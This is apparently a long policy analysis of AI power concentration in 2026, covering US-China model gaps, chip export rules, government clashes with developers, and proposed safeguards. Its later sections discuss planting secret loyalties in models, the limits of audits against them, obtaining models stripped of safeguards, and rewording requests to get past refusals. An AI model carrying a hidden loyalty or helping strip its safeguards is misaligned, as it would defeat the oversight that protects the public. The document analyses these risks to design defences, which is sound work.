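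Informal power may matter even more. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group, ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. Anthropic completed a record listing while it was suing the Pentagon. American officials can seriously harm a company that defies them, but the company can still raise money and win in court. Chinese founders who remember Ant Group have far less reason to expect that they could do either.

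By July 2026, Beijing had reportedly begun to consider tighter export controls on its most advanced models, which would let foreigners use them only under restrictive conditions (Jamison, 2026, *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*). Jamison's article is an opinion piece that relies on other reports, and he treats the plan as uncertain. Two days after the article appeared, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and scheduled the public release of its weights. The state therefore either approved of that release or chose not to prevent it.

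Future export controls could keep Kimi K3's successors inside China, which would weaken the plans of countries that want a reserve of open-weight models. Jamison also reports that a Chinese model released in June might match Mythos in cybersecurity. If it does, Beijing would have the same reason to restrict it that Washington gave for restricting Fable 5.

There is little public evidence about how Beijing used its powers over developers in 2026. A company can avoid a visible dispute by complying before anyone issues an order, so the lack of such disputes doesn't show that Chinese developers are independent. It also doesn't show that officials direct their everyday decisions. Segal's view that the Party sets the strategy fits what is known about both Ant Group and Moonshot, because the state can step in whenever it wants without running each company.

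### What each side could do

The American disputes show what officials and companies were willing to do to each other in 2026, and what they got for it.

| Lever | Used in 2026? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Government** | | |
| Excluding a supplier from defence work | Yes, against Anthropic | Courts split; Anthropic kept its limits |
| Controlling access to a model as an export | Yes, against Anthropic | Two models offline for everyone; controls lifted after 18 days |
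| Asking a developer to delay a release | Yes, with OpenAI | Approved customers only for 12 days |
| Investigating developers | Yes, several companies | Federal Trade Commission inquiry opened |
| Taking over a leading developer | No | None |
| **Companies** | | |
| Refusing particular uses | Yes, by Anthropic | Lost military contracts; OpenAI signed its own |
| Suing the government | Yes, by Anthropic over the Pentagon's designations | One win and one loss; rehearing requested |
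| Appealing to the public | Yes, by Anthropic | Support from experts and former officials; effect on decisions unclear |
| Openly defying a binding order | No | None |

Froman concluded in June that the government, not companies, would decide whether a model or a particular use of it was too dangerous. He was right about releases, since officials took Fable 5 off the market in an evening, but only partly right about uses. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits and could buy from another company, but it didn't make Anthropic drop them. The government has not yet shown that it can make an unwilling developer build what it wants.

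The government benefited from acting faster than the courts. Hegseth's formal determination took effect in March, and the appeals court ruled on it 206 days later. In that time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, released Fable 5, lost it and got it back. A ruling after six months can still protect a company's contracts and reputation, but by then customers may have long since moved on from the disputed model.

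The government was weaker at judging the technology. It learned of the flaw in Fable 5 from Amazon, and its officials then argued with Anthropic about what the demonstration meant. If one developer had a far more capable model than everyone else, its competitors might be unable to find such flaws, and officials would depend on the developer's account. Officials would still have the power to order the developer to stop, but would be less likely to know when to use it.

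A more capable developer is also harder to punish because the government needs its products. The Pentagon reportedly used Claude in wartime after falling out with Anthropic, and Mythos reportedly found weaknesses in classified government systems. In May, Michael described Mythos as a separate national security matter that the whole government was handling. If switching off a model would leave the armed forces or the banks without their best defence, a president may hesitate to do it, and the developer can use that to bargain.

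Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours even though it thought the order was wrong. A developer that planned to resist would pose a very different problem. For now, American law would still reach its staff, data centres and bank accounts, and police would not need to understand a model to enter the building where it runs. The state keeps this advantage only while it can rely on its own police and soldiers, and while the developer needs people and machines that the state can reach.

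## How far ahead one developer or country could get

A company that has the best AI for three months can do much less with it than one whose lead keeps growing. Much of the disagreement over who should control AI depends on which of these is more likely. If rivals catch up within months, competition limits any one developer's power, and a country that relies on open-weight models is never far behind. If the lead keeps growing, customers will have no comparable alternative, and the leader may be able to act before anyone can stop it. That would strengthen the case for putting the leader under public control, but it would also let the people running the public project do more damage if they abused their power.

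### Gaps between released models

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines their results on many tests into one score. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

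A difference in scores is hard to convert into months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The scores are also uncertain, with plausible ranges of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model that was nearly seven months older. AISI put open-weight models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

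AISI warned that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Most lag estimates have the same limitation. They measure the age of the closed models that open ones have already caught up with, so they leave out any ability that no open model has matched yet.

#### The assessment of Kimi K3

In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, and would take a human expert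 roughly 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was a clear advance on earlier open-weight models. It scored 32% overall on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and got six steps further in the network attack. But it never managed to run arbitrary code on a target, which would let an attacker take the target over.

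UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. An ordinary customer may therefore get more help with an attack from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

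#### Larger and smaller estimates

CAISI had evaluated another open-weight Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April, using nine tests of cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked only two months behind. DeepSeek itself acknowledged a longer lag of about three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

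The choice of test affects the measured lag because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models* used results from 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. It also found that the gap had grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside providers, which sometimes run them badly.

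In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between leading American and Chinese models at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's latest model had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's 83.4. By late November, the leading American model scored 65 on a different index and the leading Chinese model 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, which also mentions an estimate that Chinese models lag by up to nine months. The company that produces the index had recently changed its tests in a way that lowered Chinese models' scores.

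Most of this evidence fits a lag of four to nine months, and the higher end is more believable for tasks that developers haven't trained for. Rankings change quickly, however. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It was still close to the frontier, and the models that overtook it were all American, so customers of any one American company have substitutes.

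### What could make a lead grow

#### AI that does AI research

A lead could grow by itself if AI did much of the leading developer's research. Better models would speed up work on the next ones, and a competitor with weaker models would get less help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said that their models already speed up their research, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

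These claims are hard to interpret because the companies make them about their own products, and because the share of the work that AI does can be much larger than the time it saves. If AI does half of the work ten times faster while people do the other half at the old speed, the whole job takes 55% as long, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. People also have to check the AI's work, and a training experiment that occupies thousands of chips for a month takes a month even if an AI designed it. The Decoder notes that businesses in general have no reliable way to measure what AI adds to their productivity once they count error checking.

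Even a large speed-up might fade. Suppose a developer takes four months to double its AI's capability, and each doubling gives it twice as much research labour. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next two will take three months and then 2.25. If each takes three times as much work, they will take six months and then nine. The companies' statements don't show which case is closer to the truth.

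The leader also has to benefit more than its competitors. If Moonshot's models speed up Moonshot's research as much as Claude speeds up Anthropic's, both companies move faster and neither gains on the other. The leader's advantage may come mainly from having more chips, since each chip can run either an experiment or an AI researcher.

#### Models that nobody outside can use

CAISI compared only publicly released models, and the other estimates also leave out unreleased ones. If an American developer uses a new model for two months before releasing it, and a Chinese competitor releases its own immediately, a measured lag of six months is really eight. OpenAI had Astra for at least 27 days before releasing it. Chinese developers may hold models back too, so outsiders can't work out the true gap by adding a month or two.

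#### Limits on copying

A developer can narrow the gap by training its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively. Anthropic said the same month that it had seen nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with Claude, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's design.

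American companies have become better at blocking distillation. People who spoke to Reuters said the safeguards have slowed Z.ai and Moonshot (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One said Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy. A single company with a good model and weak safeguards can therefore undo much of what the others achieve.

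A developer that keeps its best model in-house hides the size of its lead and denies customers access to the model. It also stops competitors from distilling it, since they would need to query the model to train their own on its answers.

#### Renting American chips abroad

After the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, many of them rented the same chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as a result. The Commerce Department responded to this trade with a rule in November 2026, though it also claims that its rules had prohibited the trade since 2023.

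The rule took effect on 19 November. Under it, data centres need a licence to give covered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule covers companies from Macau and 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia lists the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so each chip counts for about 15,800 units and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. An analyst quoted in Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* equated an earlier limit of 790 million units with nearly 50,000 H100s, which gives about the same figure per chip.

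For a leading developer, 760 H100 chips is very few. In December 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 2,000 times as many. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take more than seven months to perform that many. GPT-5 probably took about eleven times as much computation, so training it on the same chips would take about seven years.

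A Chinese company can't easily get around the limit by splitting a training run between several small data centres. WilmerHale explains that the rule counts separate sites together if they share work "as a unified whole". The rule also covers anyone who rents chips to train a model that they then supply to a covered company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already abroad can also need a licence if their owner starts renting them to such companies.

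The effect will depend on how many licences the department grants. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), it will decide case by case, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports.

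Sources at Chinese developers already describe delays. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. The Business Times reports that safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay, and that the new rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been looking to rent chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it can train on theirs.

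These accounts are forecasts that a few anonymous people made within days of the rule taking effect. Past restrictions also give some reason to doubt them. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening chip controls because the controls pushed China to build cheaper models and rely on itself. But Chinese developers could rent American chips abroad for much of that time. If the new rule works, they will have to manage without those chips, and Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's next chip at about a seventeenth the speed of Nvidia's.

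### How a four-month lead could become sixteen

Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader and both double their AI's capability every four months, so the leader is one doubling ahead. If AI research then cuts the leader's doubling time to two months for a year, the leader's capability doubles six times that year and the follower's three times. The lead grows to 1 + 6 − 3 = 4 doublings. At its own pace, the follower would need 16 months to reach the level the leader has reached by the end of that year.

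The table changes one assumption at a time. In every row except the first and last, the leader doubles every two months.

| What happens during the year | Doublings behind at the end | Months behind, at the follower's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 1 | 4 |
| Only the leader speeds up | 4 | 16 |
| Both speed up equally | 1 | 2 |
| Copying lets the follower double every 3 months | 3 | 9 |
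| The follower steals the leader's model after 6 months, then continues at its old pace | 1.5 | 6 |
| A chip shortage slows the follower to one doubling every 8 months | 5.5 | 44 |
| A chip shortage limits the leader to one doubling every 3 months | 2 | 8 |

Stealing the leader's model lets a rival catch up completely, but the rival immediately starts falling behind again if it can't speed up its own research. With enough chips, it could use the stolen model to do research and keep up, so better security and chip controls are more effective together than either is alone.

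A chip shortage for the follower changes the result most, because it both increases the lead and lengthens the time the follower needs to make up each doubling. The 44-month figure assumes that the shortage never ends, which is unlikely, because a country in that position would spend heavily on chip factories. A lead this large would also take time to build up. If the leader sped up for only three months and the follower kept its old pace, the gap would be 1.75 doublings, or seven months.

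### From better AI to more power

A 16-month lead in AI doesn't give a country the same lead in everything else. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that the first AGI project could become a world government, but it also considers a future in which "not much" happens because progress hits bottlenecks, competitors catch up and real-world effects come slowly.

A model has no effect on the world until somebody uses it. Using it takes chips, which the leader has to divide between research, paying customers and its other aims. A developer that puts nearly all its chips into research will extend its lead but gain little else from that lead in the meantime. Generals and officials must also trust the model enough to act on its advice.

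Most physical power also requires factories. Suppose the leader's AI designs a new weapon in 1 month, but the leader then needs 12 months to build factories and 9 months to produce enough weapons, so it has its arsenal in month 22. If a rival designs the same weapon 16 months after the leader does, but already has suitable factories and needs only 6 months for production, it has its own arsenal in month 23.

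China is the obvious example of such a rival. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, leads in batteries, power generation and robotics, and is on course for about 45% of global manufacturing by 2030. AI might eventually design factories that are much faster to build, but the leader would have to build the first ones with existing workers and machines.

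Even a powerful new arsenal might not be enough against a country with nuclear weapons. The leader would need to be confident that it could prevent retaliation, because a few missiles that got through could kill millions of people. Rivals could also respond with sabotage, theft or threats while the leader was still preparing. A secret project might give them less warning, but they would probably notice dozens of new weapons factories.

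Hacking and persuasion are different because they need no factories. The best American models could take over their target in about half of the ExploitBench tasks, while Kimi K3 could do so in none. A government could use that advantage immediately. The advantage is smaller if defenders have already fixed the flaws in their systems, and defenders don't always need the best model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off OpenAI's models.

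A lead over other countries is also different from a lead over people at home. A president with exclusive access to the best AI could use it against domestic opponents even if China were only a month behind, and most of the obstacles above would hardly slow him down.

### Signs of a decisive lead

One sign that a leader is pulling away would be a lag that grows with each generation of models, for example if followers took four months to match one generation, eight for the next and sixteen for the one after. Private tests would measure the lag best, because followers can train for public ones. A single long delay would be much weaker evidence, because it might come from one failed training run or a temporary shortage of chips.

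It would be more worrying if the leader's progress sped up while its supply of chips and researchers grew no faster than before. That would suggest its AI was doing research that people couldn't have done in the same time. If competitors with similar resources didn't speed up, the leader would probably know something they couldn't easily copy. It would also be a warning sign if a developer gave up large sales to withhold a model several generations ahead of its products, unless it had a good safety reason.

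The lead would become decisive only when rivals could no longer do much about it. The leader might make its own chips without foreign machines or materials, produce new weapons faster than anyone else, or stop changing its plans when other countries made threats. In late 2026 the United States still depended on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Chinese gallium, and was negotiating with China over AI. American companies appeared to be gaining on their Chinese competitors, but no country had a decisive lead.

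Outsiders can estimate the gap between released models within weeks, but only the developer and anyone it gives access can see how fast its unreleased models are improving. A decisive lead would probably appear first in those unreleased models.

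## Whether rules can bind whoever is in control

If a company or government gained a decisive lead in AI, the executives and officials in control would be best placed to abuse it. Preventing such abuse is harder than ordinary product safety because the safeguards have to restrain the people who can most easily ignore or rewrite them.

### Published rules for model behaviour

A model specification describes how a developer wants its model to behave, and the developer trains the model to follow it. Forethought recommends that specifications tell models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone get around the developer's security or plant a secret loyalty in another model. Secret loyalties need a separate rule because planting one may not be illegal. If developers publish their specifications, outsiders can object to bad rules and check whether the model follows the specification. Forethought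 accepts that some military rules would have to stay hidden from the public, but wants several independent bodies to see them in full.

Such rules are hard to apply because much of the work of seizing power looks innocent. Someone who asks a model to find the flaws in a ministry's network may want to repair them, and lobbying is legal. Because a single conversation often isn't enough to tell whether a request is innocent, Forethought wants developers to log how people use their models and review many sessions together, taking each user's job into account.

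### Audits for secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty could pass every test of its behaviour, so auditors also need to examine how the developer made it. Forethought proposes giving them access to the model's internal workings, the training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. Planting a sophisticated loyalty may require unusual techniques, which are much easier to spot in this material than in the model's answers. If a company won't show outsiders everything, its own staff could do the deeper audit, but then the company would partly be checking itself.

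After an audit, the developer can calculate a fingerprint of the model, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the weights. If several outside bodies keep copies of the fingerprint, they can later confirm that the model an army is running is the one the auditors examined. A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the audit was sound, and it can't reveal a secret second copy of the model.

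Developers can also make a loyalty harder to plant. Forethought suggests giving different teams control of different stages of training, having several people review all the code, and paying a team to try to plant a loyalty under realistic conditions. These precautions have to hold even against senior executives. This is hard because researchers constantly retrain models as part of their work, and any retraining could produce a model that breaks the specification. Forethought says this needs more research.

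### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Officials refuse illegal orders partly because they can go to prison for breaking the law, a penalty AI systems don't face. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn of governments staffed by "AI henchmen", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get their boss into trouble. They propose requiring AI agents in sensitive government jobs to refuse illegal instructions from anyone, including the person they work for.

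One example is a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a disrespectful prisoner from getting his medicine, and the prisoner loses some of his sight. In the United States he could sue the warden for damages, and the state would probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. The AI is not a legal person, the state may be immune, and the staff who withheld the medicine believed the note.

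Because lawsuits against governments so often fail, O'Keefe and colleagues would test AI agents before the government could use them, and reject any that scored too low on obeying the law. They also suggest that courts could cancel the legal effect of an AI agent's unlawful acts, as courts already do with unlawful decisions by government agencies. They would rather train AI to follow the law than a moral theory, because people largely agree on where to find the law and courts can settle disputes about it.

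*Law-Following AI* argues that leading models can already reason about laws with some reliability. But *Bye-bye, Bluebook* (2025) found that models struggled with the detailed rules in the standard guide to American legal citations, and argues that if they can't follow those rules, they have little prospect of following contested areas of law. This is a reasonable worry about tax law, but recognising that an order to arrest the opposition is illegal is much easier than spotting a formatting error in a citation.

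A model also has to refuse illegal requests every time. If it obeys one in a thousand, someone who rewords a request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. Refusals protect people much better if someone outside the ruler's office reads the logs, because a reviewer who saw the first twenty refusals could stop the person long before the thousandth attempt.

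The law may also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Amodei gives an example in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The US government can buy data that Americans have shared with private companies, and AI could analyse it to infer intimate details of everyone's lives. A law-abiding AI system would help with this analysis unless Congress closed the loophole. It would also obey an elected leader who had changed the law in his favour.

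Amodei would give autonomous weapons an off-switch that a court or legal panel controls, and would ban their use inside the country. Forethought suggests a switch that doesn't depend on the model's training, so that it would still work if somebody had corrupted the model.

### Access for courts, legislatures and opponents

Forethought proposes sharing each AI capability according to how dangerous it is. The public, or at least representatives of every political party, could have access to AI that is skilled at strategy. AI that can hack would go first to the people who protect important systems. Military capabilities would stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing them. A developer's staff and auditors would have access to its best AI for research, so that no executive could use it to plant a loyalty that nobody else could detect.

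Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that action. Defendants would need enough computing power too, since a prosecutor with a thousand copies of a model has an advantage over a defendant with one.

Access to AI has to continue during a dispute with the government. A legislature that rented its AI from a single company could lose access in one evening, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026, so it would also need an open-weight model on its own machines.

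### Buying from several suppliers

If an army buys equal numbers of robots from three manufacturers, a secret loyalty planted by one of them affects a third of the robots. But if two of the manufacturers use the same developer's model, that developer could corrupt two thirds of the force. Forethought therefore wants the AI systems that design and operate weapons to come from several developers as well.

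Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, adds that models from different developers may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. A shared cloud provider might be able to shut down all the models without altering any of them. Using several suppliers also would not stop a president from openly telling all of them to build robots that obey him.

### A legal process for blocking a model

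Governments also need a way to stop a dangerous model without depending on an official's mood. Three days after the June order, Rozenshtein wrote that if Washington wanted to switch models on and off, Congress had to provide meaningful standards and a defined process, but he left the design open. Two days before the order, Amodei had proposed a power to block models, and Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Rasser (2026), of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, made a third proposal in July in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

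| | Anthropic's framework | Rasser's agency |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for acting | Missing or inadequate reports and evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A validated security threat, graded by severity |
| Technical findings | Independent evaluators, or eventually a government body | The agency and several accredited evaluators |
| Remedies | Fines, a ban on new releases and, in extreme cases, limits on existing models | From a patch with monitoring up to an emergency order |
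| Courts | The agency might have to sue; developers get a fast appeal | Judicial review, with the burden of proof on the government |
| Time limits | Emergency measures could lapse unless a court upholds them | 30-day review before release; 72-hour emergency review; written decision within 30 days |
| Allies | Other countries adapt the rules | Mutual recognition of evaluations, then common standards |

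If the grounds for a ban are published, companies and allied governments can know in advance what might lead to one. Independent findings would have helped in June, when officials relied on a report from Amazon that Anthropic disputed. A fast appeal is essential because an ordinary one can take months, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Rasser's agency would have handled the June dispute more gently, though not necessarily faster. Both models would have kept running during an emergency review from 12 to 15 June. If the flaw had turned out to be narrow, the agency could have ordered a patch and monitoring. But if it had imposed a temporary restriction, it could have taken until mid-July to issue its written decision, longer than the 18 days the actual order lasted. That time limit would not protect customers who can't manage without the service for that long.

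Anthropic's framework has stronger protection against officials who act on a hunch. In one version, the agency could act only after the developer's assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant danger, not on its own assessment of risk. This suits Anthropic, which had just been in a dispute with the Pentagon, but it could be too slow in an emergency. It also gives evaluators a lot of power, and developers might choose lenient ones. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the top-rated ones at random in important cases.

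The framework covers models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, from developers with over $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Kimi K2.5 would fall below the compute threshold, according to Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually be necessary.

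Rasser would build his agency around CAISI, which has tested more than 40 models or systems but has only about 30 staff. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year. He also wants the United States and allied countries to accept each other's evaluations, which would spare companies some duplicate tests and let allies see more of the evidence. Neither he nor Anthropic would give a foreign government a veto over a cut-off, so an ally that disagreed with a cut-off would still have to rely on American courts or its own alternatives.

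The larger gap is that Anthropic's framework doesn't cover seizures of power. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that makes the other three worse. A model could pass every test for these risks and still be well suited to persecuting a government's opponents. Amodei proposes his limits on the state separately from the framework, and he thinks neither companies nor governments can safely have full control.

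### How existing commitments have held

Anthropic's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In his June essay Amodei defended flexible policies in general, saying that fixed lists of requirements can use up 95% of a company's effort on things that turn out to matter little, while missing the biggest risks. That is a good reason to revise a checklist, but a pledge to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, which is when the new policy lets the company continue.

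Nobody can directly enforce the White House Accord of September. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a false public claim of compliance as deception, but its chairman is on the president's Super Intelligence Force. The accord also does not restrict what the president may ask the companies to do.

Amodei promised in September that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Anthropic already submits its systems to CAISI and the UK's AISI for testing before deployment. Evaluators inside the company could learn about models it never releases, but only if they can see how staff use those models and are free to report what they find.

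The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and make them withdraw a model from the European market. The Act doesn't cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Illinois passed an audit law, SB 315, with Anthropic's support. Congress could override state laws like this one, and Anthropic says Congress should do so only if it passes a law at least as strong.

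| Commitment | Who can enforce it | Against whom | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge to pause | Only Anthropic | Itself | Dropped in February 2026 |
| White House Accord | Nobody directly | Six companies | Signed in September 2026; first deadlines at the end of the year |
| Embedded evaluators | Only the companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | Promised in September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Commission | Developers that supply the EU market | Enforcement powers from August 2026 |
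| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois | Developers the law covers | Passed in early 2026 |

None of these would directly stop a head of government from misusing AI in their own country, but the two laws could help indirectly by making developers keep records that someone may later need.

### A secret request from a head of government

Suppose a head of government privately asks a developer for a version of its best model without safeguards. He wants to use it to break into his opponents' phones and find grounds to prosecute them.

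The published specification forbids this, which gives the staff a clear reason to refuse, but the altered model won't follow the specification. Auditors will find nothing wrong with the public model. To discover the secret version, they would need records of who copied or retrained the weights and what the company's chips were running. Training the model to obey the law doesn't help either if engineers can remove that training.

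The best time to stop the plan is therefore before anyone makes the altered version. Forethought suggests that several people should have to approve any use of a model without safeguards, or that developers should avoid making such models at all. How well an approval rule works depends largely on who the approvers are and who employs them.

| | Competing companies | National project | Joint project |
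|---|---|---|---|
| Who might learn of it | Executives and engineers at each company he asks; outside evaluators with access to internal records | Project staff; legislators if the law gives them the logs | Project staff from every member country |
| Who could refuse | The company, at the risk of losing contracts | Staff whom he can probably dismiss | Any member whose approval the rules require |
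| Who could stop it | Courts and legislators, once they know | Courts and legislators, without comparable AI of their own | Members with keys to the data centres |
| Main weakness | Another company may agree | He commands the project | The host may keep its own copy of the weights |

Competition makes it easier for him to find a willing developer but harder to keep the request secret. Suppose he has to tell four people at each company, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting him. If the first company agrees, there is a 34% chance that somebody reports him. If he has to ask three companies, the chance rises to 72%. It would fall if AI replaced most of the engineers and only the chief executive needed to know.

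He could also punish a company that refused, as the Pentagon punished Anthropic. And if a company agreed and then changed its mind, it might be unable to take the model back. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a June 2026 US national security memorandum that tells officials to make sure no company can disable AI that national security staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Soldiers need equipment that a supplier can't switch off during a battle, but the same rule would protect a president who was abusing the system. Amodei's court-controlled switch could help, because the memorandum names only companies and adversaries, not courts.

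Under competition, the opponents can at least rent good AI for their lawyers and investigators, though probably not the strongest hacking tools.

In a national project, the request would be an order, and an agency that can block dangerous models might answer to the person who gave it. Protecting whistleblowers helps little if they can report only to officials that person appointed. They need a secure way to reach a court or opposition legislators who have clearance to read the evidence.

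A joint project includes people from other countries, whom the head of government can't easily dismiss. Their governments also have reason to object if one member tries to take private control of the shared system. But the members might agree to ignore what each does to its own opponents. And if the host country has a full copy of the weights and enough chips of its own that the shared lock doesn't cover, it can run an altered model without the other members' consent.

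### When the rule-makers need restraining

The people who write these safeguards may be the ones who most need restraining. During the June dispute, the Miami Herald reported that the government and Anthropic were drafting the new review framework together. The regulator and the company it had just shut down might well know the subject best, but they could also agree on rules that suited only themselves.

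A leader could also use safeguards as an excuse to install his allies. He could create an oversight board and fill it with loyalists, fire uncooperative engineers as security risks, or require three signatures from people who all owe him their jobs. Such measures could look just like the ones Forethought recommends.

Rasser answers that the present system is already open to capture, because one company's private warning to a cabinet secretary led to the shutdown of another company's models. He would give the agency's leaders fixed and staggered terms, require the agency to publish its findings, fund it through Congress instead of industry fees, and have its powers expire unless Congress renewed them. This is a strong reply to worries about companies but a weaker one to worries about a president, who could do more harm with an agency that had clear legal power to withdraw models than with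 a doubtful reading of export law.

Staggered terms mostly delay a new president's control of a board rather than prevent it. If a board has five members with five-year terms, and one seat opens each year, a new president can appoint a majority by the third year and four of the five members by the end of a four-year term. A president who can dismiss members at will doesn't have to wait for their terms to end.

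Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of its safeguards, but replies that many people who might seize power would do so only if they had an easy chance, and that removing a safeguard can alert others who would lose from a coup. It also argues that powerful people should want these protections while nobody knows who will end up in control. This last argument should persuade a politician who expects to be in opposition one day, but not one who already plans to stay in office forever, so the safeguards need to be in place before AI can give anyone the chance to seize power.

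Rules also need institutions that can refuse the people in power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) acknowledges that the checks and balances it proposes presuppose a system of government that can distribute power. In a country where one party controls the courts, the army and the developers, there is no independent institution to review an audit report.

Some safeguards still work after one party breaks the rules, as the table shows.

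| Safeguard | The developer's executives defect | The head of government defects |
|---|---|---|
| Published specification | Fails if they secretly train a different model | Holds while the developer refuses to change the model |
| Outside audit | Works if the auditors already have full access | Works if he can't dismiss or silence the auditors |
| Law-following AI | Fails if they can retrain it alone | Holds until somebody retrains it for him |
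| Comparable AI on opponents' own machines | Works | Works, unless he seizes the machines |
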